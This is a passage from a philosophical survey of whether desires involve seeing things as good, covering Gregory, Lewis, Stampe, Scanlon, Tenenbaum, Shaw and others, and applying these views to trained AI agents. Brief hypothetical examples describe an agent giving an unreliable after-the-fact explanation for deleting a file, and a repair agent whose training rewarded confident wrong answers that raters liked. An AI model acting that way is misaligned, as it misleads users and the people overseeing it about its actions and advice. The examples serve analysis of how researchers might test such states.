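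Gregory also argues from rationality in the book. Suppose Vernon wants a milkshake and Jordan does not, although both would enjoy one equally. He thinks it makes sense for Vernon to get one in a way that it doesn't for Jordan. A mere disposition to get milkshakes would explain what Vernon does, but not why it is rational. A belief about reasons would explain why it is rational, because it is generally rational to do what one believes one has reason to do.

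The reviewer suspects that Gregory's view ties rationality too closely to desire. Someone might strongly want a latte and only weakly want to spend the money on food for a homeless person. If strong desires are beliefs in weighty reasons, then other things being equal it is rational for her to buy the latte. The reviewer suggests that a desire may make an action intelligible without making it rational. In that case, Gregory's argument from rationality gives him no advantage over the weaker views that the intelligibility argument supports.

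### How one state can be both

Belief and desire seem to have opposite directions of fit, so it is hard to see how one state could be both.

Gregory replies that these are two roles, and a single state can play both, much as a penknife can be several tools. The two directions of fit don't conflict, because they are towards different propositions. In someone who wants to read *Foundation*, the state represents it as true that she has a reason to read the book, and it represents her reading the book as something to be brought about. If she finds that she isn't reading it, she has no evidence that she lacks a reason to. If both directions of fit were towards the proposition that she is reading it, she would have to give up the state and also try to make the proposition true.

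Appetites pose a different problem, because hunger comes over us whatever we believe and has a feel that no belief seems to have. Gregory answers by separating the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat. People often want dessert when they are not hungry, and someone on a religious fast can be hungry without wanting to eat. Hungry people usually want to eat because they take their hunger to be a reason for eating.

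This is convincing for adults who can decide what to make of their hunger, but less so for a newborn baby, who cries for milk and does not seem to take anything as a reason. Gregory thinks defenders of his view can either credit such creatures with a minimal grasp of reasons or say that they have drives instead of desires.

### Believing in a reason without wanting to act

Many people seem not to want to do things they believe they have a reason to do. One of Gregory's examples is Sally, who knows she has very good reasons to stop smoking but keeps smoking. He thinks she does want to stop, which is why her situation is frustrating, but can't motivate herself enough. In his view, desires can motivate people but don't always do so, just as beer can make people drunk but doesn't always. Gregory says the same about depressed people who see reasons to act but feel no motivation.

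Another of Gregory's characters, Tabatha, has terrible teeth and knows that she should go to the dentist, but insists that she doesn't want to. Gregory imagines her phoning the dental office and saying, quite naturally, that she wants to see the dentist today. He concludes that her earlier remark meant only that she didn't want the pain.

In *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, Archer offers a case designed to resist both replies. Sam is a psychopath who enjoys torturing small animals. A philosophy course convinces him that if an act is morally prohibited, he has a normative reason not to do it. By the end of term he is completely sure that he has a reason to stop, and Archer argues that anyone who is completely sure of something believes it. But the course has not given Sam any empathy, and he has no desire to stop.

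Nothing suggests that Sam is speaking loosely, as Tabatha was. Desires sometimes fail to motivate, but this does not show that Sam has one. People have no desire to do most of the things they have no motivation to do, such as eating live cockroaches. Gregory could say that Sam's desire is too weak to notice, since people have many weak desires, as he points out in *How verbal reports of desire may mislead*. But Sam can be convinced that his reason is weighty, and on Gregory's view he should then have a strong desire.

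Someone might object that Sam can't have real moral beliefs because these require emotions he lacks. Archer replies that the example works equally well without moral beliefs. Sam could be convinced, on good grounds or bad, that he has a reason not to do whatever society frowns on, and he can know that society frowns on torturing animals without feeling anything about it.

Sam is a strong counterexample to the claim that believing one has a reason is sufficient for desire. But as Archer recognises, he is not a counterexample to the claim that desire requires such a belief.

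### Wanting what one believes there is no reason to do

Addiction is a more familiar apparent counterexample to the necessity claim. Amy is a heroin addict who craves the drug but believes she has very little reason to take it. Gregory suggests that she may have only a weak desire for heroin, which moves her far more than it should. She may also want to avoid withdrawal, which she has good reason to do. Or she may be moved by a compulsion rather than a desire. He thinks all three are probably present in real addicts.

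Archer's other objection concerns temptation, a less extreme case than addiction. Suppose I believe that nobody has any reason to do what is morally wrong, and that sabotaging a colleague's project out of resentment would be wrong. For a moment I want to sabotage it anyway, but the thought horrifies me and I resist. On Gregory's view, my wanting to do it is a belief that I have a reason to do it, so I believe both that I have a reason and that I have none. These beliefs contradict each other, so merely being tempted makes me irrational, which Archer finds implausible.

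An ordinary conflict of desires does not raise this problem. Someone who has quit smoking may want a cigarette and also want not to have one, and she can consistently believe that there is a reason to smoke and a reason not to. The problem arises only when a person wants something while believing there is no reason at all for it. The older version of desire-as-belief has the same problem with a person who wants something she believes is in no way good.

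Gregory can accept the contradiction, since people often have inconsistent beliefs. In the book he discusses ascetics who believe pleasure gives them no significant reason to do anything but still want particular pleasures. Their general belief about pleasure may conflict with their beliefs about those particular pleasures. The reviewer thinks this explanation does not work for all cases. A man who has been working in the hot sun sees a vat of red paint that reminds him of a strawberry smoothie. He feels strongly drawn to drink it, although he knows it would taste awful and is convinced he has no reason to. If he also believed he had a weighty reason to drink it, he would be far more confused than he seems to be.

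Gregory could deny that the man's attraction to the paint is a desire, as he might with Amy's craving. But the attraction is directed at the paint's appealing texture and colour, so it is more than a bodily feeling. If Gregory classes every attraction that conflicts with the agent's beliefs about reasons as a compulsion or something that merely resembles desire, no example could count against the view. He would then need an independent argument for that classification.

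### How closely desires follow the evidence

McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, uses Gregory's argument from evidence against him. Suppose you want a cup of coffee, then remember that it would be your third before noon and would make you feel sick. Your desire may disappear, as Gregory would expect. But it would be unsurprising if you still wanted the coffee while believing that you wouldn't enjoy it. By contrast, if someone has strong evidence that the shop is closed, we expect her to stop believing that it is open, and we think something has gone wrong if she doesn't. McCormack concludes that desires are systematically less sensitive to evidence than beliefs are, which is hard to explain if desires are beliefs.

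Gregory partly answers this when he discusses T. M. Scanlon's example of wanting a new computer. Scanlon describes himself eagerly looking at computer advertisements, although he judges, on reflection, that he has no reason to buy a new machine. Gregory replies that Scanlon does see some reason to have one, and would presumably take it if it were free and no trouble. He thinks Scanlon's desire is weak even though it keeps coming to mind, because how often we think of something is a poor guide to how much we want it. Gregory wants to avoid torturing people much more than he wants bacon sandwiches, but he thinks about the sandwiches more often. Perhaps the desire for a third coffee is also weak, and only seems stubborn because we keep thinking about coffee.

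Gregory also holds that beliefs about reasons are more prone to irrationality than other beliefs. McCormack points out that desires should then respond to evidence about as well as other beliefs about reasons do, and doubts that they do. Gregory could say that desires are less responsive because they include a disposition to act. But he would then need to explain how evidence controls that disposition, and one of the main attractions of his theory was that it explained how desires come under rational control.

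McCormack's argument relies on what we ordinarily expect of one another rather than on measurements of how quickly beliefs and desires change, but Gregory's examples are no better in this respect. It seems safe to say that desires often respond to evidence and often fail to. The cases where they respond do not show that desires are beliefs, because evidence might affect a desire indirectly. In another of McCormack's examples, a woman imagines drinking a coffee, then remembers that she has just brushed her teeth and realises that the mint would ruin the taste. She now pictures the drink differently and it no longer appeals to her, so her desire has responded to evidence without itself being a belief.

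### Lewis's argument from probability

In papers published in 1988 and 1996, David Lewis attacked desire-as-belief, the thesis that a rational agent desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. He argued that this thesis conflicts with the standard theory of how rational agents change their minds. He was defending Hume's view that no belief requires a matching desire, even in a perfectly rational person.

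That theory gives each proposition *A* a probability *P*(*A*), which measures how strongly the agent believes it, and a value *V*(*A*), which measures how desirable she finds it. Let *G* be the proposition that *A* is good. Lewis's argument, which Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate in a short form, runs as follows:

1. *V*(*A*) = *P*(*G*), both before and after the agent learns anything.
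2. Learning that *A* is true does not change how desirable the agent finds *A*.
3. When she learns that *A* is true, her probability for *G* becomes *P*(*G* | *A*), the probability of *G* given *A*. By line 1, this is now the value of *A*.
4. By line 2, that value has not changed, so *P*(*G* | *A*) = *P*(*G*).

By line 4, *A* and *G* are independent, so learning *A* doesn't change how likely *G* is. Line 1 has to hold whatever the agent has learned, so *A* and *G* have to stay independent however her evidence changes.

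But they cannot. Suppose *A* is that the council will build a bridge, and *G* is that building it would be good. The agent gives each a probability of 0.5 and regards them as independent. An adviser who knows whether each is true then tells her that at least one of them is.

| Possibility | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| The council will build it, and this would be good | 0.25 | 0.333 |
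| The council will build it, and this would not be good | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| The council will not build it, but this would be good | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| The council will not build it, and this would not be good | 0.25 | 0 |

The probability that the bridge would be good has risen to 0.667. Given that the council will build it, however, the probability is still 0.5, because the two possibilities in which it builds the bridge remain equally likely, so the propositions are no longer independent. By line 1, the agent now values the bridge at 0.667. If she then learns that the council will build it, her valuation must fall to 0.5 by line 1 but stay the same by line 2.

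The result does not depend on the particular numbers. If *A* and *G* are independent with probabilities *a* and *g*, the same evidence raises the probability of *G* to *g*/(*a* + *g* − *ag*) and leaves its probability given *A* at *g*. These figures are equal only if *g* is 0 or one of the two probabilities is 1, so the agent must already have been certain about *A* or *G*. Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) argue for a related result in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, that the thesis allows only agents who are opinionated or indifferent.

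Lewis needed to assume that things are either good or not good, with no degrees between, and that values fit on a scale from 0 to 1. He also assumed that the agent updates her probabilities in the standard Bayesian way, ruling out the possibilities her evidence excludes and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest. Finally, the proposition that *A* is good has to remain the same proposition when her evidence changes.

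Line 2 is compatible with the fact that people often stop wanting what they already have, because *V* measures how desirable the agent takes a thing to be, and she can still think a bridge desirable once she knows it is coming. Lewis also argued for line 2. The value of *A* is an average of the values of all the ways *A* could come true, weighted by how likely each is given *A*. Learning *A* doesn't change those weights. He thought it couldn't change the values either, because each fully specified possibility already includes the facts about what is good.

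### Replies to Lewis

Some philosophers reply by changing the equation in line 1. In *Defending desire-as-belief*, Price (1989) proposed that the value of *A* equals the probability that *A* is good *given that A is true*. The bridge in the example is then worth 0.5 at the start, after the adviser speaks, and once the agent learns that the council will build it, so the contradiction disappears. The change is natural because someone deciding how much she wants a bridge is asking how good it would be if the council built it.

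Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's answer to Price. Lewis thought Price's equation amounts to the much more ambitious claim that there is one objective good which all rational agents must desire. Campbell replies that what counts as good could differ from agent to agent, as Lewis's own set-up allows. In any case, Lewis's complaint does not affect whether an agent must see an outcome as justified in order to want it. The more relevant problem is that a conditional probability is a relation between the probabilities of two propositions, not a belief in either. On Price's version, the agent's beliefs determine her desire, but it is less clear that the desire is itself a belief.

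Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that nobody needed to accept line 1. He thinks a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, which depends on how good or bad the possible results are and how likely they are. Suppose an operation has a 0.9 chance of relieving a mild ache, which is worth 1, and a 0.1 chance of killing the patient, which is worth −100. The operation will probably do good, but its expected goodness is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so a sensible patient will not want it. Broome shows that his thesis is consistent with decision theory. But Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

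Line 2 is also open to question. Bradley and List show that the contradiction does not arise if facts about the world and facts about value are independent and the agent learns only facts about the world. The adviser's evidence, however, connects what the council will do with whether doing it would be good. Given that connection, Bradley and List see no reason to insist that learning *A* leaves its value unchanged. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, go further and argue that line 2 is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis used. But they do not rescue the original thesis, because they refute every version with only two levels of goodness without assuming line 2.

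In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) challenge the assumption that "*A* is good" always expresses the same proposition. If what it expresses depends partly on the agent's state of mind, that can change with her evidence in a way that keeps the equation true. Lewis had foreseen this move and called it "too easy", because one can nearly always find some proposition with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories of what "good" and "right" mean make their meaning depend on the agent's state of mind, so the move need not be ad hoc.

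Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, suggest that defenders of the thesis could adopt causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about and not by what it is evidence for. Defenders could also say that Lewis's result applies only to impossibly idealised agents, or that decision theory cannot express their view. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that versions of Lewis's argument also arise in most forms of causal decision theory, and that the form that avoids them is objectionable for other reasons.

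Given his assumptions, Lewis's result refutes the thesis he stated, which makes the strength of a desire depend on how *confident* the agent is that the thing is good. Gregory instead makes it depend on how *weighty* the agent believes her reason to be. I can be certain that I have a reason to pick up a penny from the pavement and hardly want to, because I know the reason is tiny. Gregory's view is therefore closer to Broome's than to the one Lewis attacked, and Archer's temptation case threatens it more directly than Lewis's result does.

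### What the view asks of a trained agent

If Gregory is right, a trained agent wants to do something only if it has a state with the content "I have a reason to do this". In *Desire as Belief* he explains that a state has this content because of its role. It responds to beliefs about what is good and to reasoning about means and ends, and it produces motivation and further beliefs about reasons. These connections match how reasons themselves work, since the fact that something is good normally gives people a reason to pursue it.

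The state that drives the radio-turning robot plays part of this role. The robot fetches a key when a cupboard is locked, and we can suppose that it stops searching a room once it finds no radios there. So it responds to evidence about how to turn on a radio. Gregory also requires it to respond to evidence about whether there is any point in doing so. If the robot learns that a radio is faulty and will electrocute its owner, and this makes no difference to what it does, then the state that drives it is not a belief about reasons.

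The engineers could change the robot's behaviour by retraining it with a penalty for turning on faulty radios, but this would not make its original state responsive to evidence. The penalty would adjust the network's weights whether or not the robot had found out anything about reasons. Even after retraining, its caution about faulty radios might be an isolated habit. If it had come to believe that danger to people is a reason against an action, we would expect it to be careful with a faulty kettle too, and to take notice when told about a danger it had never met in training.

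If a user tells a language agent that a party guest is allergic to nuts, the agent may drop the walnut cake from its plan and explain why. The explanation is weak evidence that the agent meets these conditions, because pre-training teaches a network to continue human writing, in which people often give reasons. To continue a novel, the network has to produce convincing reasons for a murderer as well as for the detective, which may require it to represent what counts as a reason for the murderer. Gregory's view requires a belief about the agent's own reasons, so judging that Caesar ought to have crossed the Rubicon does not count as a desire to cross it.

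The belief must also produce the action. Suppose an agent deletes a file and writes that the file was out of date. If it would have deleted an up-to-date file too, and written that the file was too large or in the wrong folder, its explanation is not a reliable account of what led to the deletion. Investigators could test this by giving the agent the same task with an up-to-date file and checking whether the agent still deletes it. They could also look for an internal state that represents the fact that the file is out of date as a reason to delete it, change that state directly, and see whether both the deletion and the explanation change. If an agent passed such tests with unfamiliar reasons and actions, there would be good grounds for saying that it has the kind of state Gregory describes, even if it could not talk about reasons.

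## Appearances, attitudes and functions as weaker ways of taking something to be good

A dog whining at the door wants to go out, and a baby reaching for a bottle wants milk. Neither seems to have any opinion about what is good or what there is reason to do. Critics of the guise of the good often start with such cases. Their argument also matters for AI agents, because a theory that says dogs want nothing since they lack certain concepts might exclude machines for the same reason, and a theory loose enough to include dogs might include some machines.

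The objection runs as follows:

1. Dogs and babies want things.
2. A creature can take something to be good, or to be supported by a reason, only if it has the concept of goodness or of a reason.
3. Dogs and babies have neither concept.
4. So some creatures want things without taking them to be good or supported by a reason.

In a chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna 2017), Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker use this objection against the view that desire requires a belief about goodness, but advise some caution. If dogs have no concepts, and grasping a proposition requires concepts, then a dog can't want it to be the case that it is outside. The objection would then count against almost every theory of desire, since most treat desire as an attitude to a proposition. Döring and Eker still think the belief view has a special problem, because children start wanting to play ball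 long before they acquire evaluative concepts.

### Simple beliefs or drives

Gregory replies, as with newborn babies, that such creatures either have simple beliefs about reasons or have drives rather than desires.

The first reply may credit animals with too much. A dog that runs to where a ball will land behaves as if it could calculate the ball's path, but we don't conclude from this that it has beliefs about gravity. Instinct and practice explain how it gets there, and they may also explain why it goes to the door.

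Gregory gives a more developed answer in *Desire as Belief*, based on his claim that a state is a belief about a reason because of the role it plays. A dog's state plays part of this role. If someone shuts the back door, the dog may try the front, but it can't work out means to its ends nearly as well as people can. Gregory concludes that many animals have states that resemble desires without fully being desires.

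This narrows the disagreement. Gregory can accept that the dog has a desire-like state, and whether to call that state a desire is partly a choice about words. But his view still treats small children very differently from adults. Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, describes Uma, a child who wants the ice cream at a restaurant but is too young to think about what justifies a choice. An adult's desire for ice cream can make it rational to order some, and Shaw sees no good reason to deny that Uma's desire does the same for her. Gregory would have to say that her attraction to ice cream becomes a desire only once she can think about reasons, even if she goes on choosing ice cream as before.

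Other defenders, as we have seen, avoid the objection by restricting the guise of the good to rational agents.

The remaining option is to hold that a creature can take something to be good without having the concept of goodness. Several theories of desire try to explain how.

### Seeming good

Dennis Stampe wrote, "Desire is a kind of perception." He and Graham Oddie hold that to want something is for it to appear good to you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this appearance to noticing that someone looks like Mikhail Gorbachev. Noticing the resemblance is a more complex perception than seeing white light, but it still differs from believing that the person is Gorbachev.

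Stampe argued that someone can consistently say "I believe it would be good, but it doesn't seem good to me", which is roughly what some depressed people report. But he thought nobody could consistently say "I want it, but it doesn't seem good to me". A critic will not accept this, because Setiya's smoker might say exactly that about the rest of the pack.

Oddie has a different argument, which Lauria and Deonna summarise in their introduction. He argues that our judgements about value should have some source in experience, and that this source can't itself be a belief about value. Desires would be a suitable source if they were appearances of value, because a thing can appear good to someone who doesn't believe it is good, and it can appear good when it isn't.

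Like some desires, appearances can also persist when beliefs change. In Shaw's example, Tom loves chocolate and wants a slice of a cake with a dry sponge and a lavish chocolate coating. A scientist then alters him so that touching the chocolate would hurt and cancel any pleasure. Tom believes the scientist, so he thinks the coating counts against eating the cake, but he still feels drawn to it. A rational person would give up the belief that he had a reason to eat it. If the cake merely appears good to Tom, it can go on appearing good, as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion go on looking unequal to someone who knows they are equal.

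On this view, Tom wants the cake because it seems good to him, and his desire misrepresents the cake because eating it would not be good. A desire is mistaken whenever its object lacks the goodness it appears to have, whatever the person believes.

It is less clear that appearances help with animals. Shaw argues that a consideration can appear to someone to be a reason only if she uses the concept of a reason, which would mean that Uma cannot have such an appearance. Boswell thinks appearances can represent value without concepts, perhaps in the way that we can see a precise shade of red without having a concept of that shade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that rats have even a perception-like representation of goodness. But a rat may not need to represent goodness in general. Boswell suggests that fear of a growling dog could present approaching it as dangerous, and danger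 is a particular way of being bad. It is easier to believe that a cat looks dangerous to a rat than that escaping looks good to it.

Gregory objects that appearances cannot make actions rational. If a stick in water looks bent but you know it is straight, it is rational to treat it as straight. If a cake seems good but you know it isn't, the appearance gives you no rational support for eating it. Gregory thinks desires, however, do rationally support actions. He adds that we criticise some desires as irrational, whereas nobody is irrational merely for seeing an illusion. A defender might accept that the appearance gives Tom no rational support for eating the cake, since it is far from obvious that his desire does either. On the second objection, McCormack argues that reason can affect appearances of value, as when the coffee drinker remembered that she had just brushed her teeth.

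A persistent tendency to favour something would not by itself show that it seems good to a trained agent in this sense. Suppose a delivery agent has learned to favour a route through a tunnel, but plans another route after receiving a report that the tunnel has flooded. Researchers find that an internal state still favours the tunnel and that the rest of the system has to override it. This state resembles an illusion that persists after someone stops believing it, but an old habit would persist too. Researchers would also need evidence that the state represents the tunnel as good.

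If appearances of value are the source of judgements about value, as Oddie argues, then altering the state should change what the agent judges worthwhile as well as where it drives. The state should also respond to different ways a route can be good, such as being safe or pleasant, and not just to one feature that training rewarded. An agent that passed both tests would be a serious candidate for having appearances of value, unless such appearances must also be felt.

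### Attention drawn to reasons

On Scanlon's account, a person wants something if apparent reasons for it insistently draw their attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he offered this only as a sufficient condition for desire, probably with occurrent desires in mind. To cover standing desires, one could say that the person is disposed to have their attention drawn in this way.

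Scanlon's desire for a new computer shows how such a state can be mistaken. If he is right that he has no reason to buy one, the state misrepresents the computer's new features as reasons to buy it, even though the facts it draws his attention to may all be true.

Shaw objects that this account, too, requires the concept of a reason, so it does not help explain how Uma can want ice cream. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a different problem. If Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, her attention goes to news about the game and to people discussing it, as well as to reasons for wanting the team to win. Those other effects on attention seem just as typical of desire, and an animal could show them without the concept of a reason. But if they are enough for desire, wanting an outcome does not require attending to anything that seems to count in its favour.

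Many language models have components called "attention", which determine how much each piece of text contributes to the processing of another. When a model processes the word "it", for example, these components may give weight to the noun "it" refers to. They can do this without presenting the noun as a reason for anything, so their name does not make them examples of attention in Scanlon's sense.

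A language agent would come closer to meeting Scanlon's condition if it kept returning to considerations in favour of some outcome while working on other tasks. Suppose an agent that manages a library's orders repeatedly raises the benefits of buying a particular atlas, even when its task is to order chairs. Researchers would need to check that these considerations influence its choices as reasons do. For instance, the agent should give those benefits less weight if the library already owns the atlas. If it doesn't, it may be repeating a phrase, like a person with a tune stuck in their head.

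### Goodness in the attitude

Someone who believes that it is raining takes this to be true, but her belief is about rain, not truth. If every belief had to be about its own truth, the belief that it is raining would be the belief that it is *true* that it is raining, which would be the belief that it is true that this is true, and so on without end. Philosophers therefore often say that taking something to be true is part of the attitude of believing, not part of the belief's content.

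Tenenbaum says that wanting something is a way of holding it to be good, as believing something is a way of holding it to be true. On this view, when a baby wants to drink milk, the content of its desire is just drinking milk. The baby doesn't need the concept of goodness, and Tenenbaum accepts that babies and animals have desires.

Karl Schafer holds a similar view, which Shaw discusses alongside Tenenbaum's. Schafer compares a desire to an instruction rather than a statement. The desire presents an action as something one ought to do, and a person who forms an intention endorses this presentation. Tenenbaum likewise distinguishes desire, which is only an inclination to hold something good, from intention, which is a full commitment. On both views, a desire can be mistaken even though its content is not a claim about value. If the milk is sour, for example, the baby's desire is incorrect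 in something like the way a false belief is.

Boswell thinks such views can't explain why actions make sense to the people who perform them. As Dave's case showed, an action can seem to be what one should do and still make no sense. Boswell argues the agent must see some particular good in the action. The attitude theorist therefore has to explain how one desire can present a treat as tasty while another presents a rescue as brave. Boswell rejects two possible explanations.

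Boswell proposes that if an attitude presents something as having a property it could itself have, that property is part of the attitude's content. He makes an exception for properties that only representations can have, such as truth. A belief about a fish does not present the fish as true, so truth can stay out of the belief's content. The attitude theorist might say that an appetite for a treat is an attitude of presenting things as tasty. But a treat can itself be tasty, so on Boswell's proposal tastiness is part of the appetite's content, and the attitude theorist has gone back to the view that desires are appearances with evaluative content.

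Alternatively, the particular good might come from how a person wants something. In Tenenbaum's example, Sue enviously wants to damage Ms. S's boat and throws stones at it. Her envy is a perspective from which damaging the boat appears good. But Boswell points out that Sue may not know she is envious. She may think only that Ms. S is at fault and needs to be humbled. Her envy explains her behaviour, but it doesn't let her see any point in throwing the stones, just as an unconscious motive would not have let Dave see any point in kneeling. The theorist could require Sue to be conscious of the perspective, but Boswell asks what consciousness could add except more content.

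Boswell's dilemma is about agents who act for reasons and find some point in what they do. A baby drinking milk doesn't need to see a point in it, so an attitude view could still be true of simple wanting. But attitude theorists could then no longer rely on the intelligibility argument, which is one of the main reasons for accepting the guise of the good.

Believing that drinking milk is good presents one content as true, and wanting to drink milk presents another as good. Shaw objects that attitude theorists don't explain, even in the baby's case, how presenting something as good differs from presenting it as true. The robot that turns on radios has a state that sets turning them on as something to bring about. If that is enough for taking this to be good, then any system with a goal takes its goal to be good. If it isn't enough, attitude theorists need to say what is missing before anyone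 can look for it in a network.

### What a desire is for

A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we can say something has gone wrong with it. Function views apply the same idea to desire. Saemi (2015), in *Aiming at the good*, uses an account of what practical attitudes aim at to extend the guise of the good to animals and to people who do what they think is bad. On such a view, a creature's desire can be directed at the good even if the creature has no thoughts about goodness.

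Shaw develops a detailed version for "basic" desires, which arise without any decision or deliberation, such as a sudden desire for something sweet. Shaw defines function historically. Roughly, a thing has the function of doing something if earlier things of the same type did it, and their doing it explains why this one exists.

One function can serve another. The tongue has the function of helping us swallow, and it does this partly by rolling backwards, which is also one of its functions. Shaw applies this to desire as follows:

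1. The mechanisms that produce our desires exist because they led our ancestors to eat, drink, flee and mate, which helped them survive and reproduce.
2. The mechanisms do this by giving us standing desires for things such as food and warmth, and by forming new desires through learning.
3. In the right conditions a standing desire becomes occurrent. You pass a market stall, the plump red strawberries catch your eye, and you feel an impulse to treat their appearance as a reason to eat them.
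4. People have prudential reasons, meaning reasons that concern their own good, to do things like eating and drinking.
5. So the whole system is a competence for responding to some of our reasons, as archery is a competence for hitting targets.

To treat a fact as a reason is to be disposed to respond to it in ways that would be appropriate if it were one. If you treat the strawberries' redness as a reason to eat them, you give it some weight when you decide what to do. You don't also need to think "Their redness is a reason", so Uma can want ice cream in this way. The account also fills the gap in the attitude view. A perception presents its content as true because it has the function of representing accurately. Similarly, a basic desire presents its object as favoured because it belongs to a system whose function is to produce desires for what is favoured.

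Competences sometimes lead people to the wrong thing. Adapting an example from Bernard Williams, Shaw describes someone who wants beer and sips petrol, believing it is beer. His competence is working as it should, but his false belief makes drinking the petrol look like something he has reason to do. A desire can also mislead when conditions differ from those in which the mechanism evolved. For example, a taste for sugar once led people to ripe fruit but now leads them to sweets.

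The step from survival to reasons is the weakest part of this account. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die. Their urge to spawn does what natural selection preserved it for, but it is hard to see how dying is good for the salmon. Eating and drinking are usually good for an animal, so Shaw's assumption seems safe for those desires, but it is less safe for desires that harm the animal while spreading its genes.

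It is also unclear whether a function view still deserves the name "guise of the good". Boswell holds that the agent's own access to the good must guide her. On Shaw's account, a person with a desire notices particular features and gives them weight, but treating redness as a reason may not involve seeing any good in it.

### What training could make a state for

A trained agent's history also explains why it has the states it does. Training strengthens some settings in a network and weakens others according to their effects on reward, rather than selecting among generations of animals. If we extend Shaw's definition to training, a state's function is to do whatever led training to keep it.

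Suppose a company trains a language agent to advise people on home repairs, and raters reward the answers they like. They prefer the soundest advice in 950 of 1,000 training cases and a confident but wrong answer in the other 50. The function of the agent's states could be described as "responding to the reasons customers have", which fits 950 cases, or as "producing answers that raters like", which fits all 1,000. In the 50 cases that fit only the second description, training strengthens whatever produced the confident answer.

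Although training keeps whatever produces what it rewards, it could also give a state the subordinate function of responding to reasons. Evolution likewise preserves whatever helps animals reproduce, even when it is bad for them. If Shaw is right that evolution can still give desires the function of responding to reasons, it is because responding to reasons was how desires helped our ancestors. Similarly, if the agent earned most of its reward by responding to facts that bear on a repair, such as whether a pipe carries gas, then responding to those facts helps explain why training kept the relevant state.

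The radio-turning robot does not have a state with this function. It earned the same reward whether or not there was any reason to turn on a radio, so responding to such reasons can't explain why training kept its states. This suggests that an agent is more likely to acquire the function of responding to reasons if its training is varied enough that simpler strategies would often have earned it less reward.

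Shaw's account concerns an organism's reasons to pursue its own good, but the repair agent responds to its customers' reasons. It might have its own reason to help them if helping people is worth doing for anyone who can. But it doesn't have a reason to give good advice just because training rewarded good advice, since by that standard the robot has a reason to turn on radios. A function view therefore needs an account of a machine's reasons that doesn't depend on what training rewarded.

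The engineers' intentions may give an agent's states a function, but they can't make anything appear good to the agent. Artefacts get functions from their makers' purposes, so a badly made smoke alarm is still for detecting smoke. Likewise, if engineers want the agent to give sound advice, its states may be for tracking reasons, whatever the raters rewarded. But if an engineer's purpose could also make something appear good or bad to a device, a smoke alarm would take smoke to be bad.

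A state's function affects what counts as a mistake. If the repair agent's state is for responding to reasons, it misrepresents when it favours a confident answer that would flood someone's kitchen. If the state is only for producing answers that raters like, and the raters would have liked this one, it has worked as it should. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, so researchers would have to study how training shaped the state to know whether it had made this kind of mistake.

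### Wanting without any guise

Döring and Eker think that desires need no evaluation, whether a belief or an appearance. They first deny that an evaluation is sufficient for desire. It may seem good to you that Mozart should have lived into his late seventies, but you know you can't bring this about, so you can only wish for it, not desire it. Pollyanna, a relentless optimist, is wrongly imprisoned for stealing milk. She looks on the bright side and thinks of all the time she will have for reading, but she doesn't want to be in prison.

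Their other examples are meant to show that evaluation is not necessary for desire either. During a business meeting you remember a joke that is offensive and not even funny. You see nothing good in telling it, but you feel some desire to tell it. This is a problem for the belief view, but a defender of appearances can say that telling the joke seems attractive for a moment, as smashing the racket did to the squash player.

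Pauline's desire is harder to explain in this way. She is a keen filmgoer who wants to see a new French film that has divided the critics. She will be glad she went if it is good, but will think the evening a complete waste if it is bad. She has no idea which it will be, so she suspends judgement about whether seeing it would be good. Döring and Eker add that seeing it doesn't appear good to her either, and that finding out whether the film is any good has no separate appeal. But the guise of the good requires only that she see something good in going, and the chance of seeing a masterpiece might be enough. People buy lottery tickets because they might win, without believing that their ticket will turn out to be worth having.

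Thomas plans to take a break from reading and wants to go to the kitchen to make coffee. He believes he can get coffee by going there, but he has not considered whether going is good. For the next fifteen minutes he doesn't think about the kitchen. He still wants to go, but nothing about going appears good to him during that time. A defender could say that it *would* appear good if he thought about it. Döring and Eker reply that being disposed to have an appearance is not the same as having one. This seems right, so appearance theorists must weaken their account of standing desires. The weaker account is also the relevant one for AI agents, since an agent may keep a goal in a file for days without processing it.

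A function view handles Thomas's case more easily, because a standing desire can keep its function while he thinks about something else. But it does so by not requiring the kitchen to seem any way to him, which is close to what Döring and Eker wanted to show.

They also deny that Radio Man supports the guise of the good. If he came to believe that turning on radios is good in itself, or if it appeared so to him, his behaviour would be just as bizarre, and he would also hold a bizarre opinion. In their introduction to the collection, Lauria and Deonna reply that an odd action can still be justified from the agent's point of view. If a woman sees turning on radios as good, it might be irrational for her not to turn them on, however strange we find her.

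Döring and Eker say that the original story leaves out too much for us to tell whether Radio Man has a desire. He may have a compulsion that feels alien to him and interferes with his plans. A person can allow for a compulsion in her plans, as she might for bad weather, but she doesn't plan to satisfy it. A desire disposes her to form long-term intentions, fit them into her other plans and adopt general policies. If Radio Man arranged his week around radios and made it a rule never to leave a room without checking for one, Döring and Eker would say that he was pursuing a goal, though an absurd one.

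Lauria and Deonna ask whether a policy of turning on radios would make the man's behaviour less puzzling. It probably would not, but Döring and Eker claim only that we could understand him as pursuing a goal, which we can do even if we find the goal ridiculous. The same would be true of the radio-turning robot if it could form such plans and policies. On their account, it could then want to turn on radios even if doing so had never seemed worthwhile to it.

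## Desire as a disposition to act, and whether language agents have it

Many philosophers require less for desire than Döring and Eker, who look for plans and policies before they credit someone with one. On the dispositional, or action-based, account, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants Janet to love him. If he thinks she admires people who can cook, he will tend to take up cooking, and if he learns she doesn't care about food, he will tend to try something else.

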